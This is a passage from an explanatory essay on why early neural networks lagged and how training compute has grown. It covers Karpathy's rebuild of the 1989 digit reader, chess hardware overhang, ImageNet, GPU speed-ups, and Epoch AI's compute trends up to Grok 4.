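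### Reading text and detecting fraud

Scale has helped finance a great deal in tasks where the right answer is stable and examples are plentiful. In *FinBERT*, Araci (2019) tested networks on about 4,800 sentences from financial news that people had labelled as positive, negative or neutral. A recurrent network reached 71% accuracy. The FinBERT network, which started from a language network that Google had trained on billions of words of general text, reached 86%. General training helped here, unlike in the Chronos experiments, because words in financial news mostly mean what they mean elsewhere.

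Fraud detection has moved in the same direction since HNC's Falcon. In May 2025, the payments company Stripe said it had trained a large network on tens of billions of transactions. One target was card testing, in which criminals make many small payments to find out which stolen card numbers still work. Stripe said its detection rate for such attacks on large businesses had risen from 59% to 97%. This is the company's own figure, but the task is well suited to scale because known cases of fraud keep accumulating.

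However, reading the news well does not make the models good at forecasting. In Wang's tests, the five language models that traded regularly all bought the shares with the most positive news. But the correlation between the news scores and the shares' returns relative to the market over the next five days was almost zero (0.004). Two of the models earned just as much when Wang took the headlines away.

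## Were early neural networks held back by hardware, data or methods?

Early neural networks lacked computing power, data and good methods all at once, so their history alone can't show which shortage mattered most. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tested this more directly in *Deep Neural Nets* (2022). He rebuilt the 1989 zip-code reader on a laptop, then improved it step by step with later methods and more data to see how much better a time traveller from 2022 could have made it.

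### Rebuilding the 1989 zip-code reader

The training run that took three days in 1989 took about 90 seconds on the main processor of Karpathy's laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. An A100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, was slower than the laptop. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, but this network is tiny and its weights change after every image, so most of the chip was idle. Karpathy thought a GPU could make training another 100 times faster if it processed all the images together before each change to the weights.

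The original images seem to have disappeared, so Karpathy approximated them with digits from MNIST, a later and easier collection. He shrank the digits to 16 × 16 pixels and used as many for training and testing as the Bell Labs group had. He also had to guess the range of the starting weights, because the old document appeared to have lost some of its symbols. His version misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in 1989, but it made more errors on the training digits (45 instead of 10). Because it doesn't exactly reproduce the original, his improvements are more fairly judged against its 82 errors than against the 102 from 1989.

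Karpathy first changed the way the network measures its error. The 1989 network had ten outputs, one per digit, and a smooth function squeezed each between −1 and 1. The target was 1 for the right digit and −1 for the others. If an output is close to −1 when it should be 1, the function is almost flat there, so training hardly corrects the mistake. Karpathy removed the function and turned the ten outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The error became the negative logarithm of the right digit's probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01, so a confident mistake now produces a strong correction. The network then read every training digit correctly but misread 87 test digits, because it had memorized its training examples.

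Next he switched to AdamW, a method from the 2010s for changing the weights. The simpler rule it replaced multiplies every slope by the same learning rate. AdamW uses each weight's recent slopes to choose a separate step size for that weight. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which makes memorizing harder. Test errors fell to 72.

Karpathy's third change was to shift each image by up to one pixel horizontally and vertically on every pass, so that each digit could appear in nine positions. This works like a larger dataset. He also raised the number of passes from 23 to 60, and test errors fell to 43. He had checked that extra passes without the shifts made little difference.

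Finally, Karpathy added dropout, which sets a random quarter of the values entering the largest layer to zero at every training step, so the network can't rely on any single unit. He also switched to ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero, because they work better with dropout. After 80 passes through the training data, the network misread 32 test digits. The new units alone had brought no substantial gain, so he credits most of the improvement to dropout.

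The last column of this table estimates how long each run would have taken in 1989, assuming that the time grows with the number of images the network sees:

| Version | Training images | Passes | Test errors | Time on the 1989 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| + new error measure | 7,291 | 23 | 87 | 3 days |
| + AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
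| + shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
| + dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 10 days |
| Rebuilt 1989 network, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 3 months |

With the larger dataset and all the new methods together, the network made 24 errors. A count of about 80 errors can easily vary by nine in either direction by chance, so the results of the first two changes are weak evidence of improvement, but the falls to 43 and 32 are too large to be chance. Karpathy checked the test errors while deciding what to try next, so his best results slightly overstate the network's accuracy.

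Better methods could therefore have cut errors by about 60% on 1989 hardware. Karpathy estimates that training would have taken almost four times as long, but the finished network would have read digits as fast as before. More data also helped, but it required more computing as well as more labelling. With seven times as many images and 100 passes through them, the network processed 30 times as many images in training. Even 23 passes through the larger set would have taken the workstation three weeks.

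The experiment also shows how much computing the search for methods takes. Training the five versions that used the original number of images required 209 passes in total, or about 14 minutes on Karpathy's laptop. On the 1989 workstation, it would have taken almost four weeks. These figures exclude his side checks and failed ideas, such as a miniature Transformer for images. Karpathy also already knew which methods were worth trying, because other people had spent three decades finding them.

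After these changes, he ran out of easy improvements. Further gains would probably have needed a larger network, and he concluded that the computers of 1989 would eventually have been too small for further progress.

### New chess programs on old computers

The better digit reader is a small example of hardware overhang, in which existing machines could support much more capable systems than anyone has yet built. Chess ratings give one measure of the gap. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, slowed down Stockfish 8, a strong chess program that doesn't use a neural network. He estimated that on a 486 processor from 1994, the program would match world champion Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. IBM had needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997.

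Hippke's first test compared the machines by MIPS. His second, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used Stockfish's measured speed on real old computers, in positions per second, and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached Kasparov's level around 2006, so the overhang was about ten years. The date is still rough, because by his figures a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could already reach a rating of nearly 3,000 by examining about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, his average time per move.

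His results also show that a better method helps less on a very slow machine. He repeatedly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per move. The first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered its rating by only 14 points, while the last, from 8,500 to 4,300, lowered it by 335. This left its rating at about 1,900, far below a grandmaster's.

Faster hardware does not make up for an old method either. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the old program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games it played against Stockfish on a modern computer. The essayist Gwern lists a similar result for SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Fichte and colleagues found that new solvers on old computers beat old solvers on new ones.

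Programmers could have run Stockfish 8 on a 1990s PC but could hardly have developed it there in the same way. According to a comment under Hippke's second article, developers need thousands of games to test each change to the program, so they play very fast ones, lasting about 30 seconds in Stockfish's case. A thousand such games take about eight hours. Hippke lists a 2021 processor that examines 560 times as many positions per second as a 1999 Pentium III. If the developers' computer is that fast, the same thousand games would take more than six months on the Pentium III.

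### Language models on a Pentium II

Hobbyists and companies have run small language models on old PCs too. In EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, the company describes doing so on a Pentium II that it bought for £118.88. Yeo (2025) ran the same models under DOS, an even older operating system, on machines going back to a 486. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The table gives tokens per second:

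| Machine | Model with 260,000 weights | Model with 15 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz (1990s) | 2.08 | – |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz (1996) | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II (EXO Labs) | 39.31 | 1.03 |
| ThinkPad laptop (2004) | 331.6 | 11.55 |
| ThinkPad laptop (2020) | 386.36 | 10.51 |

The larger model takes up 60 megabytes at four bytes per weight, but Yeo's 486 had only 32 megabytes of memory. EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion weights would produce 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II, or one token in nearly two minutes. The 2020 laptop is hardly faster than the one from 2004, probably because Yeo's simple program uses only one of the newer laptop's processor cores and none of its instructions for doing several calculations at once.

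Karpathy had trained the two small models beforehand, on simple stories. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running, so the Pentium II could train the 15-million-weight model on roughly 0.34 tokens per second, or 11 million tokens a year. The original Transformer trained on about 36 tokens for every weight. At that ratio, the 15-million-weight model would need 540 million tokens, which would take the Pentium II 50 years. The model with 260,000 weights would need only about eight days. An old PC could therefore run a network with 15 million weights but realistically train only a much smaller one. Both estimates ignore the extra memory that training requires.

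Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a programmer named Damien trained a very small Transformer on a PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer. According to daily.dev's summary of the project, the model has 1,216 weights, fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. Training takes 350 steps and 5.5 minutes, according to *ATTN/11*, his own account. He used whole-number arithmetic, with lower precision in the forward pass than in the backward pass, and stored the weights at the highest precision so that rounding would not erase small changes.

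Damien's program shows that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for backpropagation on toy problems, although it relies on a design from 2017 and its task, reversing eight digits, has no practical use. He also wrote a multi-layer network for the IBM 1130, a computer from 1965. FeedBagel's *XORTRAN* quotes his estimate that training would take about 30 minutes, which he couldn't check because the only IBM 1130 he could use was not fully working.

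### Hinton's four causes

Geoffrey Hinton has named four problems that researchers had to solve before neural networks became powerful. Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) quotes his list:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were "millions of times too slow".
3. Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
4. They used the wrong kind of non-linearity, meaning the fixed function in each unit.

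Hinton's figure for the computers is plausible. Karpathy's laptop was about 3,000 times as fast as the 1989 workstation, and he expected a GPU to add another factor of 100. The combined speedup would be about 300,000, which is within a factor of four of a million.

The starting weights matter because a signal passes through many layers. If the weights are so small that each layer halves the signal, ten layers shrink it about a thousandfold, and if each layer doubles it, ten layers enlarge it by the same factor. In either case, the slopes that backpropagation calculates become useless. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the range of the random weights according to the number of inputs each unit has. The Bell Labs group already did something like this in 1989.

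The choice of activation function causes trouble for a similar reason. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of the functions in successive layers. Tanh, the smooth function in the early networks, has a slope of only 0.07 when its input is 2, so after five such layers less than two millionths of the correction is left. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so it does not shrink the correction for those inputs.

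These two problems are much worse in networks with many layers. The zip-code reader had only four, which probably explains why switching to ReLU alone did so little for it. Karpathy adds that several other modern methods, such as residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), matter only in much larger networks. The computers of the time therefore held back methods as well as networks, because a researcher in 1989 who tried these methods on a network that a workstation could train would probably have seen no benefit and dropped them.

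On his blog, Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey, who had tested neural networks on share prices in 1993, considered which of Hinton's points show that progress depends on hardware. The second clearly does. He counted the better starting weights as mild evidence for theory, since someone had to understand the problem. He thought ReLU's history was weak evidence for hardware, for two reasons. Theorists had delayed its adoption because they believed a unit needs a slope everywhere, and ReLU has none at zero. It is also still hard to explain fully why ReLU works better. He suspected that researchers find such methods by testing many possibilities, which takes computing power. He drew no conclusion from the small datasets.

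### Could more images have done it?

The case for data rests mainly on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building it at Princeton in 2007. Her previous dataset had 9,000 pictures. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", and many researchers doubted that existing methods would benefit from so many images.

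Labelling was the main obstacle. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the images. Li then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the work took two years. Three people checked each picture in the final collection, for a total of 42 million checks.

In 2010 Li started a yearly competition with 1.4 million of the pictures in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won the first two years with only small gains over earlier work. In 2012 a neural network, AlexNet, had the right answer among its five best guesses for 85% of the pictures, 10 percentage points more than the 2011 winner. The images had been publicly available since 2009, so data alone did not produce the improvement.

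More computing power alone would not have been enough either. AlexNet had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and a network that large can easily memorize a small dataset, as Karpathy's did with 7,291 digits. According to Understanding AI, LeCun had neither fast enough chips nor enough images for such a network in the early 1990s, and collecting the images would have been hugely expensive before Google and Mechanical Turk. The data also depended on computing, because assembling it required search engines, large hard drives and a worldwide network of people with PCs.

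In *Ten Years after ImageNet*, Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022) called learning from labelled examples "effectively solved" for cognitive tasks, provided there are enough high-quality labels. Predicting share prices does not meet that condition, because the labels are free but mostly noise.

### Funding and opinion

Neural networks were also out of fashion. The Understanding AI article describes a 2008 lecture at Princeton that left its writer thinking they had become a backwater, while Li's team was building ImageNet in the same building. Li recalls that most people in her field saw the neural network as a dusty museum piece. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet, has said that the ideas already existed but researchers lacked data, computing power and "conviction" that a large network would work (quoted in Gwern, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020).

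Skepticism about neural networks is a weak explanation for the delay on its own, because networks had performed poorly on larger and more complex images in the 1990s, and support vector machines did as well on many tasks. When a neural network clearly beat its rivals in 2012, opinion changed quickly. Within months, Google bought the company that Hinton and his students had formed, for $44 million.

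Money also mattered less by then than in the 1960s, when a research group that lost its funding lost its computer too. Hinton's group had used Nvidia's GPUs for speech recognition in 2009. After recommending them to a thousand researchers, Hinton asked Nvidia for a free one. Nvidia refused, but the group still got two GTX 580 cards for AlexNet, the same cards that video game players used.

### Ideas that suit the hardware

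The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2020 that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the hardware and software of its day. Neural networks fit this argument, because the computers of the 1980s suited symbolic AI, while neural networks gain from chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia developed such chips for video game graphics. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for other work. According to Understanding AI, the company's chief executive wasn't thinking about neural networks at the time.

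Hooker's argument also explains why a single speed figure can mislead. A method benefits from new hardware only if it uses the hardware's new features. Karpathy's small network ran faster on a laptop than on a far more powerful GPU, and Yeo's program gained almost nothing from 16 years of progress in laptops. Hooker worried that chips built especially for neural networks would narrow research by making every other approach relatively more expensive to try.

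The neural network chips of the early 1990s complicate the view that early neural networks were held back by a lack of suitable hardware. Bell Labs' ANNA chip was well suited to convolutional networks, yet it led to no breakthrough. However, ANNA could only run networks that had already been trained, and suitable hardware must also help with training.

### Did cheap computing have to come first?

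In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, Gwern combines hardware, methods and opinion into a single explanation. He begins by arguing that with the right methods, researchers could have built impressive networks on supercomputers years before 2012, and success would have justified the cost. But they could find those methods only by building many networks that failed, and nobody gives away supercomputer time for that.

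Rival approaches made this worse. With a slow computer and little data, a researcher gets better results by building in knowledge by hand, as Tesauro did when he gave TD-Gammon his own measures of a backgammon position. A general method that would improve most with more computing power looks worst at this stage, so it attracts little money and few people. In Gwern's account, neural networks overcame this neglect only when a failed experiment cost almost nothing. By then the hardware was so far ahead of the methods that progress seemed sudden. He writes that with the right methods from the start, people would have seen gradual improvement from the 1980s on.

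There is good evidence that better hardware led to better methods. Karpathy's 14 minutes of training would have taken almost four weeks in 1989, and Stockfish's developers depend on test games that an old PC could not have played in a reasonable time. McCluskey's point about ReLU is also consistent with this. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern admits that he once dismissed the hope that better hardware would bring better methods, but writes that "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come."

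Methods that people found early and then ignored are harder to interpret. Gwern himself says that researchers introduced residual connections in the 1980s, to no effect, and that others reinvented them in 2015. This contradicts the claim that nobody could find the right methods without cheap computing, but it fits his weaker claim that nobody could tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them at scale. If that is true, a list of early inventions does not show that ideas alone were enough.

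The weaker claim is also harder to refute, because both late discoveries and neglected early ones seem to support it. A method would count against it if it made a clear difference on the computers of its time and needed little computing to test, but people still took many years to find or adopt it.

Backpropagation became popular only in 1986, but earlier computers could probably have run it on small problems. Damien's programs suggest that a 1965 computer could have trained a multi-layer network on XOR in about half an hour, and that a 1970s minicomputer could have done more. Because a single layer can't learn XOR, success would have answered a well-known objection. Backpropagation was also derived mathematically, not through a long series of failed prototypes.

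Gwern argues that backpropagation would have made little difference in the 1950s because the networks of the time were too small. That is convincing for that decade but less so for the late 1970s. A computer a tenth as fast as the 1989 workstation would have taken a month to train the zip-code reader, and Tesauro accepted a run of that length for TD-Gammon. If Moravec is right that a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS of computing power from 1960 to 1990, speed alone does not explain why nobody trained a digit reader ten years earlier. However, fifty month-long trials would have taken more than four years.

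Shifting the images by a pixel is a smaller counterexample. It cut the errors of Karpathy's network from 72 to 43 and would have taken about eight days to test in 1989. Karpathy found no mention of the idea in the original article, although LeCun and colleagues used distorted digits in 1998.

ImageNet does not fit Gwern's order of events either. He expected successful prototypes to come first and justify the creation of large datasets. Li built ImageNet before neural networks had shown any such success, and she was hardly thinking about them. The images became available in 2009, and a network made good use of them only three years later. For recognizing photographs, then, a complete overhang, in which the chips and images were available but the method was not, lasted three years at most.

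In a post titled *nature of progress in deep learning*, Karpathy asks what could have made AlexNet possible ten years earlier and can't think of any single thing. He gives much of the credit to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and image search possible. Neither CUDA nor Mechanical Turk existed in 2002.

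## How fast has training compute grown, and what drove it?

Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, close to the rate at which computers improved. Since then it has doubled about every six months, far faster than computers have improved, because companies have used many more chips and run them for longer.

### The first long series

Sevilla and colleagues chose their 123 milestone systems mainly from published papers. A system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or a place in the history of the field. Systems from 2020 onward were too new for such criteria, so the researchers used their own judgement.

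If a paper did not report its training compute, they estimated it from the network's operations or the chips' running time, counting only the final run. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute over time. On such a line, every year adds the same number of powers of ten, and the doubling time follows from the slope (0.301 is the logarithm of 2):

doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ powers of ten gained per year

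| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 months |
| 2010–2022, without the very large models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 months |
| Late 2015–2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 months |

For the first period, the article gives doubling times of 18, 20 and 21.3 months in different places. The lowest may come from rounding the slope to 0.2 powers of ten per year, which gives 18 months. Ending the fit in 2011 instead of 2009 gives 19.6 months. All of these are close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

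### How far to trust the early points

Nineteen systems in 58 years is about one every three years. Old papers are harder to find, and many leave out the training time. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for errors by randomly multiplying each estimate by a number between ½ and 2, but some early estimates could easily be off by more than a factor of two.

Even large errors would not change the long trend much, because it covers nearly 33 doublings. If the 1952 starting value were wrong by a factor of 30, a line from 1952 to 2010 would still give a doubling time of about 18 to 25 months.

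Individual systems can lie far from the fitted trend. TD-Gammon used 2 × 10¹³ FLOP in the early 1990s, about a hundred times as much as the trend would suggest. The estimates for the 1989 zip-code reader and the 1998 LeNet-5 are very near the trend's values for those years, about 6 × 10¹⁰ and 2 × 10¹² FLOP.

The trend also seems to contradict Moravec's claim that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, since training compute grew more than 100,000-fold over those thirty years. Longer runs explain part of the difference, because going from a ten-minute run to a month-long one on the same machine multiplies training compute by more than 4,000. The trend is also based on milestone systems, which are not typical programs.

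### Were the largest models a separate group?

The third row of the table begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that played the board game Go at a professional level. Sevilla and colleagues identified a group of models from late 2015 onward that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the main trend. They attributed the jump to large companies with large budgets. Rough estimates put the cost of AlphaGo Zero (2017) at $35 million and that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million.

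They picked out this group by eye, chose a statistical threshold to match, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. It still helped them explain two earlier results that seemed to conflict. Using 15 systems, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI had found that compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Lyzhov had then argued that growth almost stopped, because GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. If a few expensive projects jump ahead of the trend, growth looks faster while they appear and slower afterwards.

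Later estimates weaken the case for a separate group. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. Most of AlphaGo Zero's computing went into playing practice games, and much of the difference may come from whether those games are counted as training. On the new figures, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the apparent standstill disappears.

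Epoch AI dropped the separate group in its 2024 update and instead followed the ten largest models at any time. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, slowing to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that growth was faster at first because early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available. Under this explanation, developers could increase compute quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP, when they needed large dedicated clusters of chips.

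### The latest estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for leading language models at 5-fold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval runs from 4-fold to 6-fold. For all notable models since 2010, Epoch AI gives 4.4-fold in one place and 4.7-fold in another. These are some of its estimates for single models:

| Model | Date | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
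| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Leading companies now publish few details of how they train their models, so a larger run may have gone unreported.

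The 2024 update recommended a growth rate of 4- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI had no data on Grok 4 at the time, so the model can be used to check that rate. Training compute growing 4-fold a year from GPT-3 would reach 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and growing 5-fold a year it would reach 1.2 × 10²⁷. The estimate for Grok 4 is between the two, near the lower end.

### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

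The change of pace around 2010 coincided with a change of hardware. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, which form a table, or matrix, with one row for each unit. To run the layer, the computer multiplies each weight in a row by the matching input and adds up the products. Each row's result is independent of the others, so a thousand small processors could compute one row each at the same time.

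An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, which are good at programs with many different steps and decisions. A graphics processor has hundreds or thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. Its designers built it that way because a video game repeats the same calculation for every pixel. The forward and backward passes of a neural network also consist mostly of this kind of repetition.

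Processing examples in batches helps further. With 100 images at once, the same layer has 100,000 independent sums to compute, which keeps more cores busy. The chip can also fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all 100 images, so it spends less time waiting for data.

Researchers had tried graphics processors for neural networks by 2005, but the early speed-ups were modest. Before Nvidia's CUDA software, programmers had to express their calculations as drawing operations, which made the programs hard to write and debug.

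### Speed-ups of 40 to 70 times

In 2009, Raina, Madhavan and Ng of Stanford University published one of the first large demonstrations of training on graphics processors, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data. One version of their abstract reports a speed-up of up to 70 times over a dual-core processor, and another reports 55 times. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks. Sparse coding, another method they tested, ran only 5 to 16 times faster than earlier programs.

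Cireşan, Meier and colleagues returned to ordinary backpropagation and fully connected networks in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). Many researchers thought such networks did not work with many layers, because the corrections shrink on the way back to the first layers. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether these networks failed or only needed more training time.

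They could hardly have tested this on an ordinary processor. Spreading the work over many computers was slow because the computers had to wait for each other's messages. Special instructions for doing several calculations at once could make a processor at most four times faster. The MNIST training images took up almost 50 megabytes, too much for the fast memory inside any processor of the time.

A GTX 280 graphics card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast. Before every pass through the data, the program stretched, rotated and warped all the training digits, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. Larger networks generally did better:

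| Units in each layer | Weights | Training time | Test errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500, 10 | 1.34 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 1500, 1000, 500, 10 | 3.26 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500, 10 | 6.69 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500, 10 | 12.11 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| Nine layers of 1000, then 10 | 8.86 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

Training the best network would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed. The training required over 10¹⁵ weight updates, or at least 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, more than 2,000 times the training compute of LeNet-5.

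Cireşan and colleagues called their error rate of 0.35% significantly better than the previous record of 0.39%. But the difference is only four digits out of 10,000, and a count of 35 errors can easily vary by six through chance. A safer conclusion is that an old, simple method had caught up with much more complicated ones. Cireşan and colleagues suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, but training on warped images, a method from 2003, must also have contributed.

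Like Karpathy's rebuilt zip-code reader, these networks updated their weights after every image. But their layers had up to 2,500 units, which provided enough parallel calculations to keep a graphics processor busy.

The follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), reports a speed-up of more than 50 times. Such figures depend on the ordinary-processor program used for comparison, because a well-written one can be several times as fast as a simple one. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues estimated in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that moving to graphics processors sped up training by about 35 times. That is roughly five doublings, or more than eight years of growth at the pre-2010 rate.

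### AlexNet

AlexNet made this hardware famous. Its designers, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained it for about 90 passes over 1.2 million ImageNet images, which took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split the network between the two.

Their winning entry had a five-guess error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the outputs of several networks, while a single network had an error rate of about 18%. Reaching 15.3% therefore took several times the compute of the single training run that Epoch AI lists.

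The two cards' combined speed in that run works out to about 10¹² FLOP/s. At the speed of the workstation that trained the zip-code reader, the run would have taken about 60,000 years.

Enough ordinary processors working together could also reach this scale. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls this "scaling out", as opposed to "scaling up" with graphics processors. A few months before AlexNet, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines for three days. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only slightly more than AlexNet's. By these estimates, one gaming card did as much work per day as about 200 of the machines, so a university group that couldn't afford a thousand computers could train at a similar scale with two cards.

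Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump in training compute when AlexNet appeared in 2012. They date the new era from 2010 because several groups were training large networks on graphics processors by then. Starting the fit in 2012 instead leaves the doubling time almost unchanged, at 5.7 months.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

The switch to graphics processors could happen only once, and AlexNet had already benefited from it. Yet Grok 4 used about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet, or 30 more doublings. Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 among three causes, using 63 models that were each among the ten largest when they came out:

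| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | about 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | about 27% |

Because the three factors multiply, Epoch AI calculated each factor's share of the growth from its logarithm. Multiplying the factors gives growth of about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold Epoch AI measured directly, because data on all three factors isn't available for some models. Chips may also have spent slightly more of their time on useful arithmetic, but there were figures for only 22 models.

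No similar breakdown covers the whole period since 2012, but we can make a rough one by comparing AlexNet with Grok 4, if we assume that Grok 4 trained for 100 days, 18 times as long as AlexNet, on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. An H100 can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and at 40% of that rate it would do 800 times as many operations per second as one of AlexNet's cards. xAI would then have needed about 145,000 chips to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 70,000 times as many as AlexNet used. A longer run would need fewer chips, but the increase in their number would still be the largest factor. Part of the gain in chip speed comes from using 16-bit numbers instead of more precise 32-bit ones.

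A faster chip usually costs more, so it doesn't necessarily deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Even if it had grown that fast since AlexNet, it would have risen only about 160-fold, while training compute rose a billionfold. Epoch AI also reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the rates don't cover exactly the same years. By this estimate, about three-quarters of recent growth comes from higher spending and one-quarter from cheaper computing.

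Larger clusters also finish a given training run sooner. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI supercomputers have become 2.5 times as fast each year since 2019. GPT-3's training run took two weeks, but xAI's Colossus supercomputer could repeat it in less than two hours. Developers have used the extra speed to train larger models, and the length of leading runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

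### Could anyone afford it?

Thompson and colleagues warned in 2020 that this growth could not continue for long. Sevilla and colleagues summarize their argument as saying that progress was becoming infeasible because demand for computing was growing faster than hardware was improving. Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in 2022 and thought a slowdown might already have begun.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as it did the year before, the cost of the largest run more than triples every year. Starting from GPT-3's estimated $4.6 million, the cost would reach about $2 billion in five years.

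Companies have so far paid for the growth in training compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars, while energy made up 2–6% of the total. The paper projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continues.

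Total spending on computing has risen even faster at some companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include experiments and running the models for customers, so they are not the cost of a single training run. Still, a leading company could spend far more than the training runs of 2020 required.

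Thompson and colleagues were therefore right that better hardware could not sustain the growth by itself, but they underestimated how much companies would spend. Lohn and Musser were also partly right, but they based their projection on a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than 11-fold growth a year, and growth since then has been about 5-fold a year. It is unclear whether money and electricity can support even that rate for much longer.

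### From the zip-code reader to Grok 4

The zip-code reader of 1989 used about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. The average doubling time between them follows in three steps:

- growth: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵
- number of doublings: the logarithm of 8 × 10¹⁵ divided by the logarithm of 2, or about 53
- time per doubling: 36 years × 12 ÷ 53 ≈ 8 months

Training compute did not actually double every eight months for 36 years. Dividing the period at AlexNet gives one doubling a year before 2012 and one every five months afterwards. The result also depends on which systems one compares:

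| From | To | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code reader, 1989 | Grok 4, 2025 | 53 | 8 months |
| Zip-code reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 | 12 months |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Grok 4, 2025 | 30 | 5 months |
| TD-Gammon, about 1992 | Grok 4, 2025 | 45 | 9 months |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | Grok 4, 2025 | 48 | 7 months |

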